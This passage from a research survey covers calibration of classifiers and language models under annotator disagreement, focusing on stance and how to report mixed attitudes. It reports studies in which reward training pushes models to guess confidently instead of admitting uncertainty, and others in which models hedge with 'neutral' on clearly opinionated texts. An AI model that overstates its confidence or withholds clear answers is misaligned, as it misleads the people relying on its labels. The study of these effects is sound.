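Tao and colleagues also ran a toy experiment with artificial data points that formed three clusters on a plane. Imaginary annotators agreed completely about the two outer clusters but split 70/30 over the middle one, so the majority label there was always the same. The researchers trained a small neural network on the majority labels and then applied temperature scaling, again using majority labels.

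| Measured against | ECE before scaling | ECE after scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 3.25% | 1.11% |
| Annotator distribution | 6.26% | 9.64% |

For the second row, they drew a random annotator's label for each point, calculated ECE, and averaged the result over 100 draws. The chosen temperature was 0.62, so scaling made the network more confident, which was right for the outer clusters but not for the middle one. If the three clusters were equal in size, complete confidence about the middle one would produce an error of 30 percentage points there and 10 overall, which is close to the observed figure. Two other standard corrections gave almost the same result, so the problem lay in the labels rather than in temperature scaling.

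### Results on real data

Tao and colleagues then compared different labels for choosing the temperature, using two models on each of four datasets. Two of the datasets, CIFAR-10H and ChaosNLI, have labels from many real annotators for each item. The table gives ECE measured against the annotator distribution.

| Dataset and model | No scaling | Majority labels | One random annotation per item | Full annotator distribution |
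|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H, ResNet-50 | 4.97% | 4.29% | 1.45% | 1.51% |
| CIFAR-10H, ViT-B/16 | 4.99% | 4.48% | 0.81% | 0.85% |
| ChaosNLI, RoBERTa-Large | 27.79% | 10.55% | 2.82% | 3.22% |
| ChaosNLI, DeBERTa-v3 | 35.97% | 11.63% | 3.20% | 3.45% |

Temperature scaling with majority labels made calibration worse in the toy experiment, but it helped here because the models were already so overconfident. On ChaosNLI it removed well over half of the calibration error. However, the temperatures it produced were still too low. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10H, fitting to majority labels gave a temperature of 2.03, while fitting to the annotator distribution gave 3.18.

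One random annotation per item worked about as well as the full distribution in all eight combinations, with a difference of at most 0.6 percentage points. The log-loss calculation predicts this result. Temperature scaling sets a single number from hundreds or thousands of items, so chance differences between annotators largely cancel out. A team that can afford only one annotation per text can therefore correct a classifier's average confidence, as long as it assigns annotators at random.

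The majority-label method did worse on CIFAR-10H when each image had more annotations. More complicated corrections didn't help either. One still learns from majority labels but adjusts all the scores separately and in combination. RoBERTa's error was 11.55% with this correction, compared with 10.55% with simple temperature scaling.

Many datasets include only gold labels, so Tao and colleagues also tried a method that needs no other annotations. They calculated the average probability the model assigned to options other than the majority label, spread that amount evenly over all the options in every label, and chose the temperature using these softened labels. This reduced RoBERTa's error from 10.55% to 4.16%. The method depends on that average being close to the level of disagreement among annotators, and for one skin disease model it reduced the error only from 17.04% to 15.49%. The annotators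 in both skin datasets were simulated, so those results are weaker evidence about real disagreement.

These corrections make confidence more accurate on average, but not necessarily for each text. Suppose a classifier gives its top label a probability of 70% for two texts, when 90% of annotators would choose that label for one text and 50% for the other. Its ECE could still be zero, because agreement averages 70%. Changing the temperature can't fix this, because texts with the same scores would still get the same probabilities. The classifier would have to learn which texts people disagree about.

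### Gaps in language and vision

Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, used a measure that does compare the two distributions text by text. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the classifier's probabilities and the annotators' shares, then averages over all N texts:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ Σ (fₖ − πₖ)²

Dogah scaled each classifier once with single labels and once with annotator distributions, then compared the resulting Brier scores, for which lower is better. Dogah called the difference the calibration gap. The study covered three image models on CIFAR-10H and three language models on each of two parts of ChaosNLI, making nine configurations. All nine had a gap, averaging 0.079 for language and 0.003 for images. All nine also had a gap when isotonic regression was used instead of scaling.

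It is not very surprising that every gap was positive. Dogah chose the second temperature to minimise the same Brier score on half of the annotated items and then tested it on the other half, which gave that temperature a built-in advantage. The size of the gap is more informative. For BERT-large on the part of ChaosNLI drawn from the SNLI dataset, the score was 0.318 with single labels and 0.265 with annotator distributions, a reduction of about 17%.

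Some of the language gap may come from the texts rather than the labels. Dogah fitted the first temperature on a separate validation set and the second on ChaosNLI items, which its creators had selected for disagreement. Tao and colleagues used the same items for both and still found a large difference. The contrast with images also reflects the choice of datasets, since people disagree about few of the photographs in CIFAR-10H.

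The language models were small by current standards, with 66 million to 340 million parameters, and Dogah makes no claim about larger ones. On the part of ChaosNLI drawn from the MNLI dataset, the tested models chose the right one of three options only 50% to 53% of the time, which Dogah describes as near chance. Without that part, the average language gap is about 0.049, still many times the gap for images.

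Dogah also suggests that larger models have larger gaps. On SNLI, the gap rose from 0.045 to 0.053 as the models grew, but accuracy fell from 75% to 53%. The largest model's poor accuracy could explain the trend just as well as its size.

### Evidence from stance data

Neither Tao and colleagues nor Dogah used stance data, but the mathematics applies to any labels, and stance annotators disagree enough for the effect to matter. Agreement averaged about 67% on ChaosNLI and 73% on the SemEval stance tweets before filtering. The size of the effect for stance would have to be measured.

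Muscato and colleagues come closest to answering this question. They used web pages that search engines had returned for 57 queries on controversial topics. Three annotators had labelled each page as pro, against, neutral or not about the topic. The researchers trained one set of classifiers on majority labels and another on soft labels. The table shows the results for their better model, RoBERTa-large, on 139 test pages.

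| Training labels | Accuracy against majority labels | Average confidence | ECE against majority labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 56% | 57% | 0.04 |
| Soft | 60% | 49% | 0.12 |

The classifier trained on majority labels was more confident, as the theory predicts, but slightly less accurate. The difference in accuracy was six pages, so it could easily be due to chance. By the usual standard, this classifier was well calibrated and the other was underconfident.

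That standard can't show whether the first classifier was overconfident about how the annotators would label a page. Muscato and colleagues didn't report ECE against the distribution of the annotators' labels. They had also removed every page on which all three annotators disagreed, though they acknowledge that those pages would have been valuable for studying disagreement.

Two other features of the study make the difference in confidence hard to interpret. The researchers converted votes into soft labels with a function that gives every option some probability, so even a page with unanimous votes may have had a label below 100%. That alone could have lowered the second classifier's confidence. They also had GPT-4 Turbo summarise the longer pages before training, and a summary could leave out one side of a mixed article that the annotators had read in full.

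A direct test would train the same classifier on majority labels, on one random annotation per text, and on majority labels after filtering, then compare each version's predictions with labels from annotators excluded from training. The test set would have to be unfiltered and include texts with no majority label. *SCRum-9* (2025), a multilingual dataset of replies to rumours on social media, has much of what this test needs. It keeps each annotator's stance label, confidence and second choice, and it breaks majority-vote ties at random instead of discarding the text.

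## Do language models settle on one reading too readily?

A chat model can label stances without having been trained on a stance dataset, so it won't necessarily have the overconfidence that majority labels produce in a classifier. But it can become overconfident in another way, because its later training rewards answers differently from its early training.

In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next word by minimising log loss. As with a classifier, that loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the real proportions. Later, in reinforcement learning, the model writes whole answers and is rewarded for good ones. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the model was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.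 *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that pretrained models are often reasonably well calibrated and that training on human preferences frequently makes them overconfident.

### What a right-or-wrong reward teaches

Imagine a post whose gold label has a 60% chance of being "favour" and a 40% chance of being "against", perhaps because annotators disagreed and the dataset kept one answer at random. The reward is 1 for matching the gold label and 0 for anything else. A model that answers "favour" with probability p earns, on average,

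0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.2p

This keeps rising until p reaches 1, whereas log loss was lowest at 0.6.

| What the model answers | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Always "favour" | 0.6 |
| "Favour" 60% of the time and "against" 40% | 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 |
| Always "mixed", when no gold label is "mixed" | 0 |

If "favour" had even a 51% chance of being the gold label, training would push the model towards giving that answer every time. Understanding the text better would not change this, because a model that registered both the gratitude and the hatred in the parent's post about the congestion charge would still score highest on average by naming whichever side annotators chose more often. Adding "mixed" to the gold labels would change the best answer only for texts where "mixed" was the most likely label.

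Kalai and colleagues prove a similar result about abstention. If a correct answer earns a point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, abstaining is never the best policy, because any answer with some chance of being right has an average reward above zero. Of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined, including tests of science, mathematics and programming, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but under its rubric an admission of ignorance could still score below a fair answer containing invented facts. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers end up with models that guess because they want high scores on such benchmarks.

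They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability c then expects

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is above zero only if c is greater than t. With a threshold of 50%, a wrong answer costs one point, so answering "favour" at 60% confidence earns 0.2 on average. With a threshold of 75%, it costs three points and the same answer loses 0.6, so the model should say that it doesn't know.

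That would be a sensible response to the campaigner's plea to turn up at the town hall, which doesn't show which side she is on, but a poor one to the parent, who says plainly what they think. And if the dataset had no "mixed" label, the accurate answer would be marked wrong and lose three points. The penalty would discourage guessing without encouraging the model to report ambivalence.

This arithmetic applies most directly to training on questions with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems. When the reward comes from human rankings, people may prefer a response that sets out both sides. The concern is therefore that models learn to commit to one answer on other tasks and then do the same when attributing stance.

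Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, found a modest effect of this kind. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with a right-or-wrong reward on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. Its expected calibration error on six other datasets, covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense, rose from 0.40 to 0.46, so the pretrained model was already badly overconfident when stating its confidence in words. The good calibration reported for GPT-4 applies to the probabilities a model computes for possible answers, which can be accurate even if its stated confidence is not.

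Training may also leave a model able to produce the alternatives even when they don't appear in its answers. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, trained Qwen3-8B with a right-or-wrong reward on medical cases that had several plausible diagnoses. When they drew three separate answers for each case, only 62% of the answers were distinct, compared with 99% when they asked the same model to list three diagnoses in one response. The first diagnosis on the list was correct 42% of the time, compared with 50% for a single answer. But the model could evidently still produce other diagnoses, which a prompt that demands exactly one label doesn't allow.

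### Rewards that also score confidence

Damani and colleagues tried to correct the incentive by making the model state a confidence q with each answer. If a is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

a − (q − a)²

The second term is a Brier score, which penalises confident mistakes and hesitant correct answers. The table applies the formula to the post with a 60% chance of the gold label "favour".

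| Answer | Stated confidence | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| "Favour" | 60% | 0.36 |
| "Favour" | 100% | 0.20 |
| "Against" | 40% | 0.16 |
| "Mixed", when no gold label is "mixed" | 0% | 0 |

If an answer is correct with probability p, the average penalty is smallest when q equals p. The average penalty is then p(1 − p), and the average reward is p². Since p² rises with p, the model still does best by choosing the most likely answer and accurately stating how likely it is.

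Some proper scoring rules would not work here. If log loss replaced the Brier score, answering "favour" at 60% confidence would earn 0.6 − 0.67 = −0.07 on average. The model could earn 0 instead by giving an answer that was certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues prove that their result holds for the Brier score and for similar rules with bounded penalties.

The method worked well on the questions used for training. On HotpotQA, the calibration error was 0.37 with the ordinary reward and 0.03 with the new one, while accuracy was almost the same, at 63.0% and 62.1%. Most of the improvement came from the change in reward. Prompting the ordinarily trained model to start by analysing its uncertainty reduced the error only to 0.34. On the six unfamiliar datasets, the new reward gave an error of 0.21, less than half that of the ordinary reward but still large. When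 the researchers sampled several answers to the same unfamiliar question, the confidence figures for incompatible answers often added up to more than 100%.

For stance, it is unclear what "correct" should mean. The reward teaches a model to state the probability that its answer will match the gold label. If that label is the majority vote of five annotators, and 60% of all annotators would choose "favour", the right confidence to state is 68%, as the earlier calculation for majority voting showed. With 25 annotators it is 85%. A user who saw "favour, 85%" could easily think that 85% of people read the post as favourable, though only 60% of annotators would.

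If each gold label came from one randomly chosen annotator, the stated confidence would return to 60%. That figure would still measure how readers split rather than whether the author is ambivalent.

Puri and colleagues extended the reward to lists of answers, giving a point for each answer in a set of valid ones. If a dataset recorded both "favour" and "against" as valid for the parent's post, a model that named both would earn two points before the confidence penalty. If the dataset recorded only one valid answer per post, naming both would earn one point on either the parent's post or the campaigner's. The reward can therefore teach a model to distinguish the parent from the campaigner only if the dataset already distinguishes them.

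### Do model answers vary where people disagree?

The most recent detailed comparison uses emotions, not stances. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,000 Reddit comments, each labelled by three to five people who chose from 27 emotions and "neutral". The researchers collected 40 answers per comment from each of four models, using several settings for how much the answers varied, and treated the share of answers giving each label as the model's distribution. They measured its distance from the annotators' distribution by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common. They also checked whether a model's answers varied more for comments that people disagreed about.

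| Model | Distance from annotators | Correlation between model and human variety |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.56 | 0.23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| RoBERTa, trained on this dataset | 0.30 | 0.47 |

The low correlations mean that a model's answers vary only slightly more when people disagree. These correlations are better evidence of misplaced certainty than the distances, because a model can also be far from the annotators if it spreads its answers over the wrong emotions. Even for comments on which all the annotators agreed, the four chat models had distances between 0.31 and 0.56, compared with 0.10 for RoBERTa.

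Two of the emotion labels, approval and disapproval, are close to stance, and both were among the five that the researchers rated as having the fewest clues in the wording. The models' answers had an average correlation of 0.19 with people's across those five, compared with 0.47 across the five with the clearest clues, such as gratitude and love. Three of the models used "neutral" 12 to 14 percentage points less often than people did and overused disapproval, while Qwen3-8B used "neutral" 16 points more often.

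Sampling a model's answers repeatedly may understate how well it can predict disagreement. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, compared sampling with asking a model directly what proportion of annotators would choose a label. On texts with strong disagreement, asking directly gave the more accurate estimate in 98% of comparisons. Asking directly also revealed more than sampling did for the medical diagnoses.

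Ni and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether training models to reason helps. They compared DeepSeek-R1 and its smaller versions, which developers had trained on problems with checkable answers, with ordinary chat models built on the same base models. The tasks were identifying hate speech, judging which chatbot response was more helpful, and detecting positive, negative and ambiguous emotion. For each task, they picked 200 texts on which between a third and a half of annotators had disagreed with the majority. The table gives the average error in the estimated share of annotators, in percentage points, across five model sizes and without worked examples in the prompt.

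| Task | Chat model answering at once | Chat model reasoning step by step | Reasoning-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 27 | 20 | 24 |
| Hate speech | 23 | 21 | 22 |
| Positive emotion | 29 | 24 | 26 |
| Negative emotion | 28 | 22 | 26 |
| Ambiguous emotion | 22 | 19 | 25 |

Reasoning seems to help, since the chat models did best on every task when they reasoned step by step. The reasoning-trained models did worse than these step-by-step chat models on all five tasks, although they usually beat a chat model that answered at once. They won only 18% of 50 comparisons, which included tests with and without worked examples. Making them think for longer didn't reliably improve their estimates. Results were mixed on randomly chosen texts, many of which caused little disagreement.

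None of these averages is good. Because the researchers had chosen texts with close splits, a program that always answered "50%" would never have been wrong by more than 17 points. But that strategy relies on the fact that the texts were disputed, which is information the models did not have.

To look for an explanation, Ni and colleagues read a sample of 40 texts on which the reasoning-trained DeepSeek-R1 and its chat counterpart had given different estimates. In 85% of them, DeepSeek-R1 focused on the labelling guidelines and assumed that everyone would apply them the same way, while the chat model considered how people from different backgrounds might respond. The researchers suggest that training on mathematics and code encourages the first approach. That fits the reward arithmetic, but the models date from early 2025 or before, and their training may have differed in other ways too.

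Overconfidence also varies from model to model. *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal, 2026) reports an average calibration error of 12.2% for Gemini-2.5-Flash on text classification tasks such as detecting toxic language, while the smaller Qwen3.5-9B was already reasonably well calibrated. Both results were scored against single gold labels, so they don't measure how well the models tracked disagreement.

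### Neutral and mixed texts in stance tests

Li and colleagues also tested models on 2,584 remarks from Chinese conversations. Most errors were about whether a remark expressed a stance. GPT-5.6 matched the gold label for 75% of the remarks, and 620 of its 655 errors involved "neutral". The other 35 confused "favour" with "against". For Claude Sonnet 5, 609 of 710 errors involved "neutral". The two cheaper models confused "favour" with "against" far more often, 275 times for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 462 times for Qwen3.8-Flash, though most of their errors also involved "neutral".

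These counts don't show whether the models chose a side too readily, because Li and colleagues combined errors in both directions, such as labelling a neutral remark "favour" and labelling a favourable one "neutral". On the English dataset, all four models scored highest on "neutral". Most disagreements between human annotators in *Mawqif-XT* were also between "none" and one of the sides. The instructions defined "neutral" so broadly that the models had no clear label for an ambivalent author.

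In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini agreed with the human sentiment label on 92.25% of statements from film reviews and GLM-5.1 on 95.25%. Most disagreements involved statements with both positive and negative aspects. The human label for "light, cute and forgettable" was positive, but both models chose negative. Their explanations described "light" and "cute" as mild praise but gave more weight to "forgettable".

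If those explanations reflect how the models reached their answers, the models detected both sides and dropped one when they had to choose a label. Zhang calls this step projection. It is hard to call their answer an error, because a different human annotator might have weighed the words the same way. The problem is the single label, which hides the mixed reading given in the explanations.

### Models that hedge on clear texts

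Several studies found the opposite problem. *Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs' Zero-Shot Stance Detection?* (2025) instructed models to answer "favor" or "against" for tweets about American politicians, all of which had one of those labels in the dataset. A version of Llama gave some other response for 61% of the tweets and a version of Mistral for 22%, compared with 0.04% for a GPT model. The researchers counted anything other than those two labels as neutral, so the figures may include refusals and badly formatted answers as well as hedging.

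*MultiSoc-4D* (2026) reports that models labelling Bengali social media posts tended to choose "neutral" even when the wording expressed sentiment. The models also missed a lot of sarcasm and hate speech. The "neutral" label was so common in the data that overusing it reduced their accuracy only slightly.

Whether a model overcommits or hedges may depend on how directly the text addresses the target. In *SICI*, Niu and Zhang (2026) had GPT-4o-mini rate pairs of text and target on seven sources of difficulty, including whether the text names the target, how indirectly it expresses a stance and how much background knowledge it requires. They combined the ratings into an index from 0 to 1 and examined how the behavior of four older models, including GPT-4o, changed as the index rose.

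On easier tweets from SemEval-2016, the models' typical mistake was answering "against" when the gold label was different. On the hardest tweets they tended to answer "none", and did so for 68 of the 87 whose gold label was "against". For tweets with an index between 0.7 and 0.8, the stronger GPT-4o answered "none" 84% of the time, compared with 55% for GPT-4o-mini. In VAST, the English dataset that Li and colleagues also used, 250 of the 288 hardest texts had the gold label "none", so that answer was usually right for difficult texts.

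Prompting tended to replace one kind of error with the other. Niu and Zhang tried 15 methods on 187 hard tweets, including retrieving facts from Wikipedia and having several copies of a model debate, and none beat the plain prompt's accuracy of 58%. A debate between copies representing different cultural camps labelled 105 tweets "favour", when only five had that gold label. In a separate analysis, a prompt meant to clarify whether the text was about the target made the model answer "none" for 92% of texts, when the correct share was 46%.

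The index gives high scores for label ambiguity to both mixed and underspecified stances, so it doesn't distinguish the torn parent from the campaigner whose post is unclear. Answering "none" could be sensible caution about the campaigner, but for the parent it would discard two clearly stated opinions. A low rate of wrong guesses therefore doesn't by itself show that a model handles ambivalence well.

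### Summaries, rewrites and conversations

People often ask a model to summarise or reply to a text without giving it a list of labels to choose from. The model could then report a mixed attitude in full, but it could also leave out the weaker side. Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee (2025) found that chatbots' summaries of scientific research often omitted details that limited the conclusions, and so stated them more broadly than the originals did. A summary of a personal post could lose "but I hate what it does to the shop" in the same way. However, limits on a scientific finding differ from one side of a mixed attitude, and a summary that kept both sides could still misrepresent their relative strength.

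Rewriting can even reverse the apparent stance. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) used a classifier to compare human texts with language models' rewrites of them. For one model and the SemEval texts on abortion, 16.64% of the texts classified as "against" became "in favor", while 1.69% changed in the other direction. Such reversals should have been rare if the rewrites had simply dropped the weaker side, because the stronger side would have remained. The imbalance suggests a lean towards one side, either in the rewrites or in the classifier.

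In conversation, users may have mixed feelings about their own plans. *Can Conversational AI Counsel for Change?* (2025), a study of dietary advice, cites earlier evaluations in which language models understood what users were asking for but struggled to recognise the motivation of people who were ambivalent about changing their behaviour, especially those who were thinking about a change but hadn't committed to it. An assistant can fail to recognise ambivalence with or without choosing a side. If a user writes at length about a job offer, the assistant might choose a side by helping to draft an acceptance letter. It could also miss the ambivalence without choosing a side, by explaining how to weigh up job offers to someone who has already listed every reason for and against.

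## What should a model report when an attitude is mixed?

An assistant that detects mixed feelings needs a way to report them other than assigning probabilities to "favour" and "against". A model that gives each label 50% avoids picking a side, but it reports only that the two labels are equally likely, not that the author holds both views.

### Three posts with the same probabilities

Suppose a classifier was trained on labels from annotators who had to choose "favour" or "against", and it gives 50% to each label for each of three invented posts about the congestion charge.

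| Post | Why the annotators split | What would settle the question |
|---|---|---|
| "I could vote either way. My daughter can breathe, and my brother is losing customers." | They had to choose a side for an author who hasn't chosen one | Nothing yet |
| "Another charge for drivers. Exactly what this city was missing." | Half of them miss the irony | The author's other posts, which all oppose the charge |
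| "Charge the delivery lorries, by all means. Charging nurses on the night shift is indefensible." | Some give more weight to the lorries, others to the nurses | A separate question about each group |

The classifier may be exactly right about the annotators in all three cases, but only the first author is ambivalent. The second firmly opposes the charge, and the third has a firm view on each of two separate questions.

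The probabilities of two labels must add up to 100%, so one determines the other. Evidence that raises the probability of "favour" must lower that of "against", even when a post contains strong evidence of both. This flaw led Kaplan to replace one attitude scale with two.

### Reading a probability as an attitude

In *Voting Booklet Bias*, Egli, Mamié and colleagues (2023) tested whether the Swiss government's booklet for the September 2022 popular vote, which is meant to inform citizens, made neutral statements. They trained a classifier on x-stance, a collection of 67,000 comments by Swiss political candidates, each labelled as for or against a proposal. They treated a probability near 50% as a neutral stance.

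Since the classifier had no neutral label, the researchers derived one from its probabilities. They counted a statement as neutral if

|p − ½| ≤ σ

Here p is the probability that the statement favours the proposal, and σ is the standard deviation of p across all statements on the same issue. They acknowledged that a lack of evidence for either side doesn't make a stance neutral, but used the word "neutral" for simplicity.

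For two linked pension reforms, the classifier's median probability of "favour" was above 90%, yet most statements were labelled neutral. That is possible only if σ was above 0.4, so the neutral band ran from below 10% to above 90%.

The rule gives stranger results when the statements' probabilities differ sharply. If half the statements had a probability of 95% and half 5%, σ would be 0.45 and all of them would count as neutral, even though the classifier was confident about every one. If all the probabilities were between 58% and 62%, σ would be at most 0.02 and none of the statements would count as neutral.

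A probability near 50% can also reflect gaps in a classifier's training. The pension statements looked slightly more balanced in French and Italian than in German. Egli and colleagues suggest that the classifier was less certain about French and Italian because most of its training comments were in German, and that this uncertainty pulled the probabilities towards 50%. The training data contained no Italian comments, so the Italian result is no reason to think that the Italian booklet was more neutral.

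### "Mixed" and "cannot tell"

"Mixed" means that the author holds more than one view, so it is false if the author has only one. When the evidence doesn't show what the author thinks, a model can report "cannot tell", which can be true whatever the author's view is. Reading more posts by the same author usually shows which label applies, as with the campaigner and the parent.

A text can show that its author is ambivalent and has a net stance without showing which side the author favors. An example is "I have mixed feelings about the charge, but I know how I'm voting."

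Recent instructions to annotators and models still blur the distinction between neutrality and uncertainty. *Quantifying the Sources of Instability in LLM-Based Stance Analysis of Public Discourse* (2026) used DeepSeek-V4-Flash to label sentences from 41 speakers as positive, negative or neutral. The model was prompted to prefer "neutral" when uncertain, so the results can't separate sentences with a neutral tone from sentences that were hard for the model to interpret.

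*Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) comes closer to separating mixed attitudes from annotator uncertainty. Its annotators marked whether a sentence expressed an emotion, a moral judgement or an appreciation of something, and they could mark more than one. They could also record uncertainty about their choice in another column. But the guidelines listed "the sentence expresses multiple attitudes" as a possible reason for uncertainty, although an annotator can be sure that a sentence expresses several.

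A stance can be unclear for more than one reason. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* distinguishes ambiguity, where there is too little context to infer what a speaker meant, from vagueness, where a concept is poorly defined. The campaigner's plea is ambiguous, so more context would help. The post about parking fees is a case of vagueness, which annotators could settle only with a better definition of "favour".

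### Six ways to report the parent's attitude

The table shows how six formats could describe the parent who wrote "I'm grateful for it and I hate it".

| Format | Possible report | What it captures | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label | Against | A side, if the author has one | The gratitude, and any doubt about the label |
| Probabilities over labels | 50% favour, 50% against | How uncertain the label is | That both views are present |
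| Added "mixed" label | Mixed | That both views are present | Their strength, the reasons and any net stance |
| Separate strengths | For: 4 out of 4. Against: 4 out of 4 | How strong each side is | The reasons, and how sure the model is |
| Stance for each aspect | Air quality: for. Local shops: against | What each view is about | How the author weighs the aspects |
| Prose | "Grateful for cleaner air, angry about the harm to a brother's shop, and doesn't say which matters more" | Reasons, conditions and any net stance | Easy counting and scoring |

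A single label is easy to collect and count. In *Introducing the United States Secretary of State (USSOS) Speech Dataset* (2026), a language model gives each sentence +1, 0 or −1 for the speaker's stance towards a foreign government, including its leaders, policies and conduct. A sentence that thanked a government for help with trade and condemned its prisons would still get only one number.

Separate strengths for and against distinguish ambivalence from indifference, but averaging over uncertainty can make a one-sided author look ambivalent. Suppose the campaigner clearly has a strong view but could be on either side. The possible scores are (4, 0) and (0, 4), and their average, (2, 2), describes moderate mixed feelings that the campaigner doesn't have. The model should therefore report the two possibilities separately instead of averaging them.

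**A stance for each aspect** is easier to check if it comes with evidence. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) examines the reasons evaluators gave when comparing two versions of a text. Annotators using its codebook list each criterion an evaluator used, record the evaluator's attitude to each version separately, and note one or two supporting phrases. Two people, and then three language models, applied the codebook to 98 pairs of explanations. A stance model could likewise quote "air she can breathe" beside "air quality: for". The stances on separate aspects still can't be combined into an overall stance unless the author says how much each aspect matters.

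**Prose** is the only one of these formats that can easily include a condition, as in "the author supports the charge if the council compensates shops". It is also the hardest to use at scale. Two models could describe the same attitude in different words, and an agency with 10,000 comments would have to sort the descriptions into categories before counting them. Prose can also be too vague to be wrong, as in "the author has complicated feelings about the charge".

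A short structured report would avoid most of these losses. For the parent, it could list cleaner air as a reason for the charge and harm to the shop as a reason against it, give the net stance as "not stated", and include a separate confidence level for this reading. For the campaigner, it would list no reasons on either side and give low confidence in any net stance.

### A rule against weighing the two sides

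Adding a "mixed" label raises the question of how much of each side a text must contain. Reich, Thoms and Schrimpf (2025), in *Introducing HALC*, tested a strict requirement as part of a method for turning codebooks written for people into prompts for language models. One of their tests involved identifying the tone, not the stance, of 2,902 paragraphs from the annual reports of the 30 companies in Germany's DAX stock index. Human coders had labelled 20.4% of the paragraphs as ambivalent.

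The prompt requires the code "ambivalent or unclear" whenever a paragraph contains good and bad news as separate facts. The model may not treat one side as more important, even if the bad news is only a side note. But if the bad news makes the good news more impressive, as with growth in a difficult market, the paragraph counts as positive. The model still has to judge whether the difficult market is a separate fact or just the background to the growth.

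This rule avoids the question of whether the two sides are equally strong. Annotators in the experiment by Äyräväinen and colleagues agreed less when they had to decide this. The ambivalent paragraphs were still difficult for the better of the two models, Gemma 4, which agreed with the human coders at an alpha of 0.60 on them and between 0.66 and 0.80 on the other four categories. Qwen 2.5 reached 0.48 on the ambivalent paragraphs.

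The main objection is that the rule hides a net stance. A company that doubled its profits and closed one small office would get the same code as one whose year was half good and half bad. In stance data, a committed supporter of the congestion charge who mentioned one drawback would get the same label as the parent. "Favour" would then include only people who mentioned no drawbacks, so a count of the labels would understate support. *DynaSent* has the opposite problem, because it reserves "mixed" for sentences with no clear overall sentiment, so it doesn't record a supporter's reservations.

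Two questions would work better than one. The first is whether the author expresses views on both sides, which can be answered without weighing those views against each other. The second is which side the author favors overall, with "not stated" as a possible answer.

The code also combines ambivalence with lack of clarity, and the procedure made this worse. Reich and colleagues ran each model five times on every paragraph and assigned "ambivalent or unclear" if no code appeared at least three times. A paragraph that a model coded "neutral" twice, "positive" twice and "no reference to the company" once would be labelled "ambivalent or unclear", although none of the five answers indicated bad news.

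Better agreement with human labels wouldn't necessarily fix such problems. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) recommends auditing a codebook before using it with a language model, and reading the disputed texts to find out why the labels differ. The model may have made an error, the codebook may be badly worded, or the human label may be wrong. Some disputes can be resolved only with a new rule about what the researchers want to measure. Researchers seem to need such a rule to decide how small a reservation can be before an attitude stops counting as mixed.

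### Scoring a report that can say "mixed"

The Brier score can measure how much a model gains by reporting a mixed attitude correctly. It compares the probabilities the model gives to favour, against and mixed with the correct answer, where the correct option counts as 1 and the others as 0. A lower score is better.

Suppose the author turns out to be ambivalent. A model that gave 0.5 each to "favour" and "against" scores

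(0.5 − 0)² + (0.5 − 0)² + (0 − 1)² = 0.25 + 0.25 + 1 = 1.5

A model that put 0.9 on "mixed" and 0.05 on each side scores

(0.05 − 0)² + (0.05 − 0)² + (0.9 − 1)² = 0.0025 + 0.0025 + 0.01 = 0.015

The even split is a hundred times worse, although it may seem a cautious way to describe an ambivalent author. The next table adds two other reports and shows each report's score if the author turns out to be in favour.

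| Report (favour, against, mixed) | Author is ambivalent | Author is in favour |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.05, 0.05, 0.9 | 0.015 | 1.715 |

The even split is the right report for the campaigner if pleas like hers come equally often from each side and never from ambivalent people. It would then always score 0.5, while a confident "mixed" would score 1.715. If the author is ambivalent with probability m, and otherwise equally likely to be on either side, the even split scores 0.5 + m on average and the confident "mixed" scores 1.715 − 1.7m. The confident "mixed" does better once m is above 45%.

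These scores depend on correct labels for ambivalent authors. If a dataset labels the parent "favour" because it has no "mixed" option, the accurate report scores 1.715 and the misleading even split scores 0.5.

The Brier score also doesn't measure how close a wrong answer is. A model that puts all its probability on "favour" scores 2 whether the author is ambivalent or entirely against, though it is half right about the ambivalent author. Reporting separate strengths for favour and opposition allows partial credit. If the model reports (4, 0), its squared errors add up to 16 for an author at (4, 4) and 32 for an author at (0, 4).

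### Scoring against a divided group of annotators

Researchers seldom know what an author thinks, so they usually score models against annotators' labels. Baan and colleagues showed that expected calibration error against majority labels penalises a classifier for matching the annotator distribution.

One proposal is to compare the classifier with the annotators one text at a time, using three measures. For example, annotators might split 50% favour, 40% against and 10% neither, while a classifier gives 50% favour, 10% against and 40% neither.

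- The first measure compares entropy, which shows how spread out the answers are. It finds no error here, because both sets contain the same three numbers.
- The second checks whether the labels are in the same order, and they are not.
- The third is the share of probability that would have to move to make the two match. Here it is 30 percentage points.

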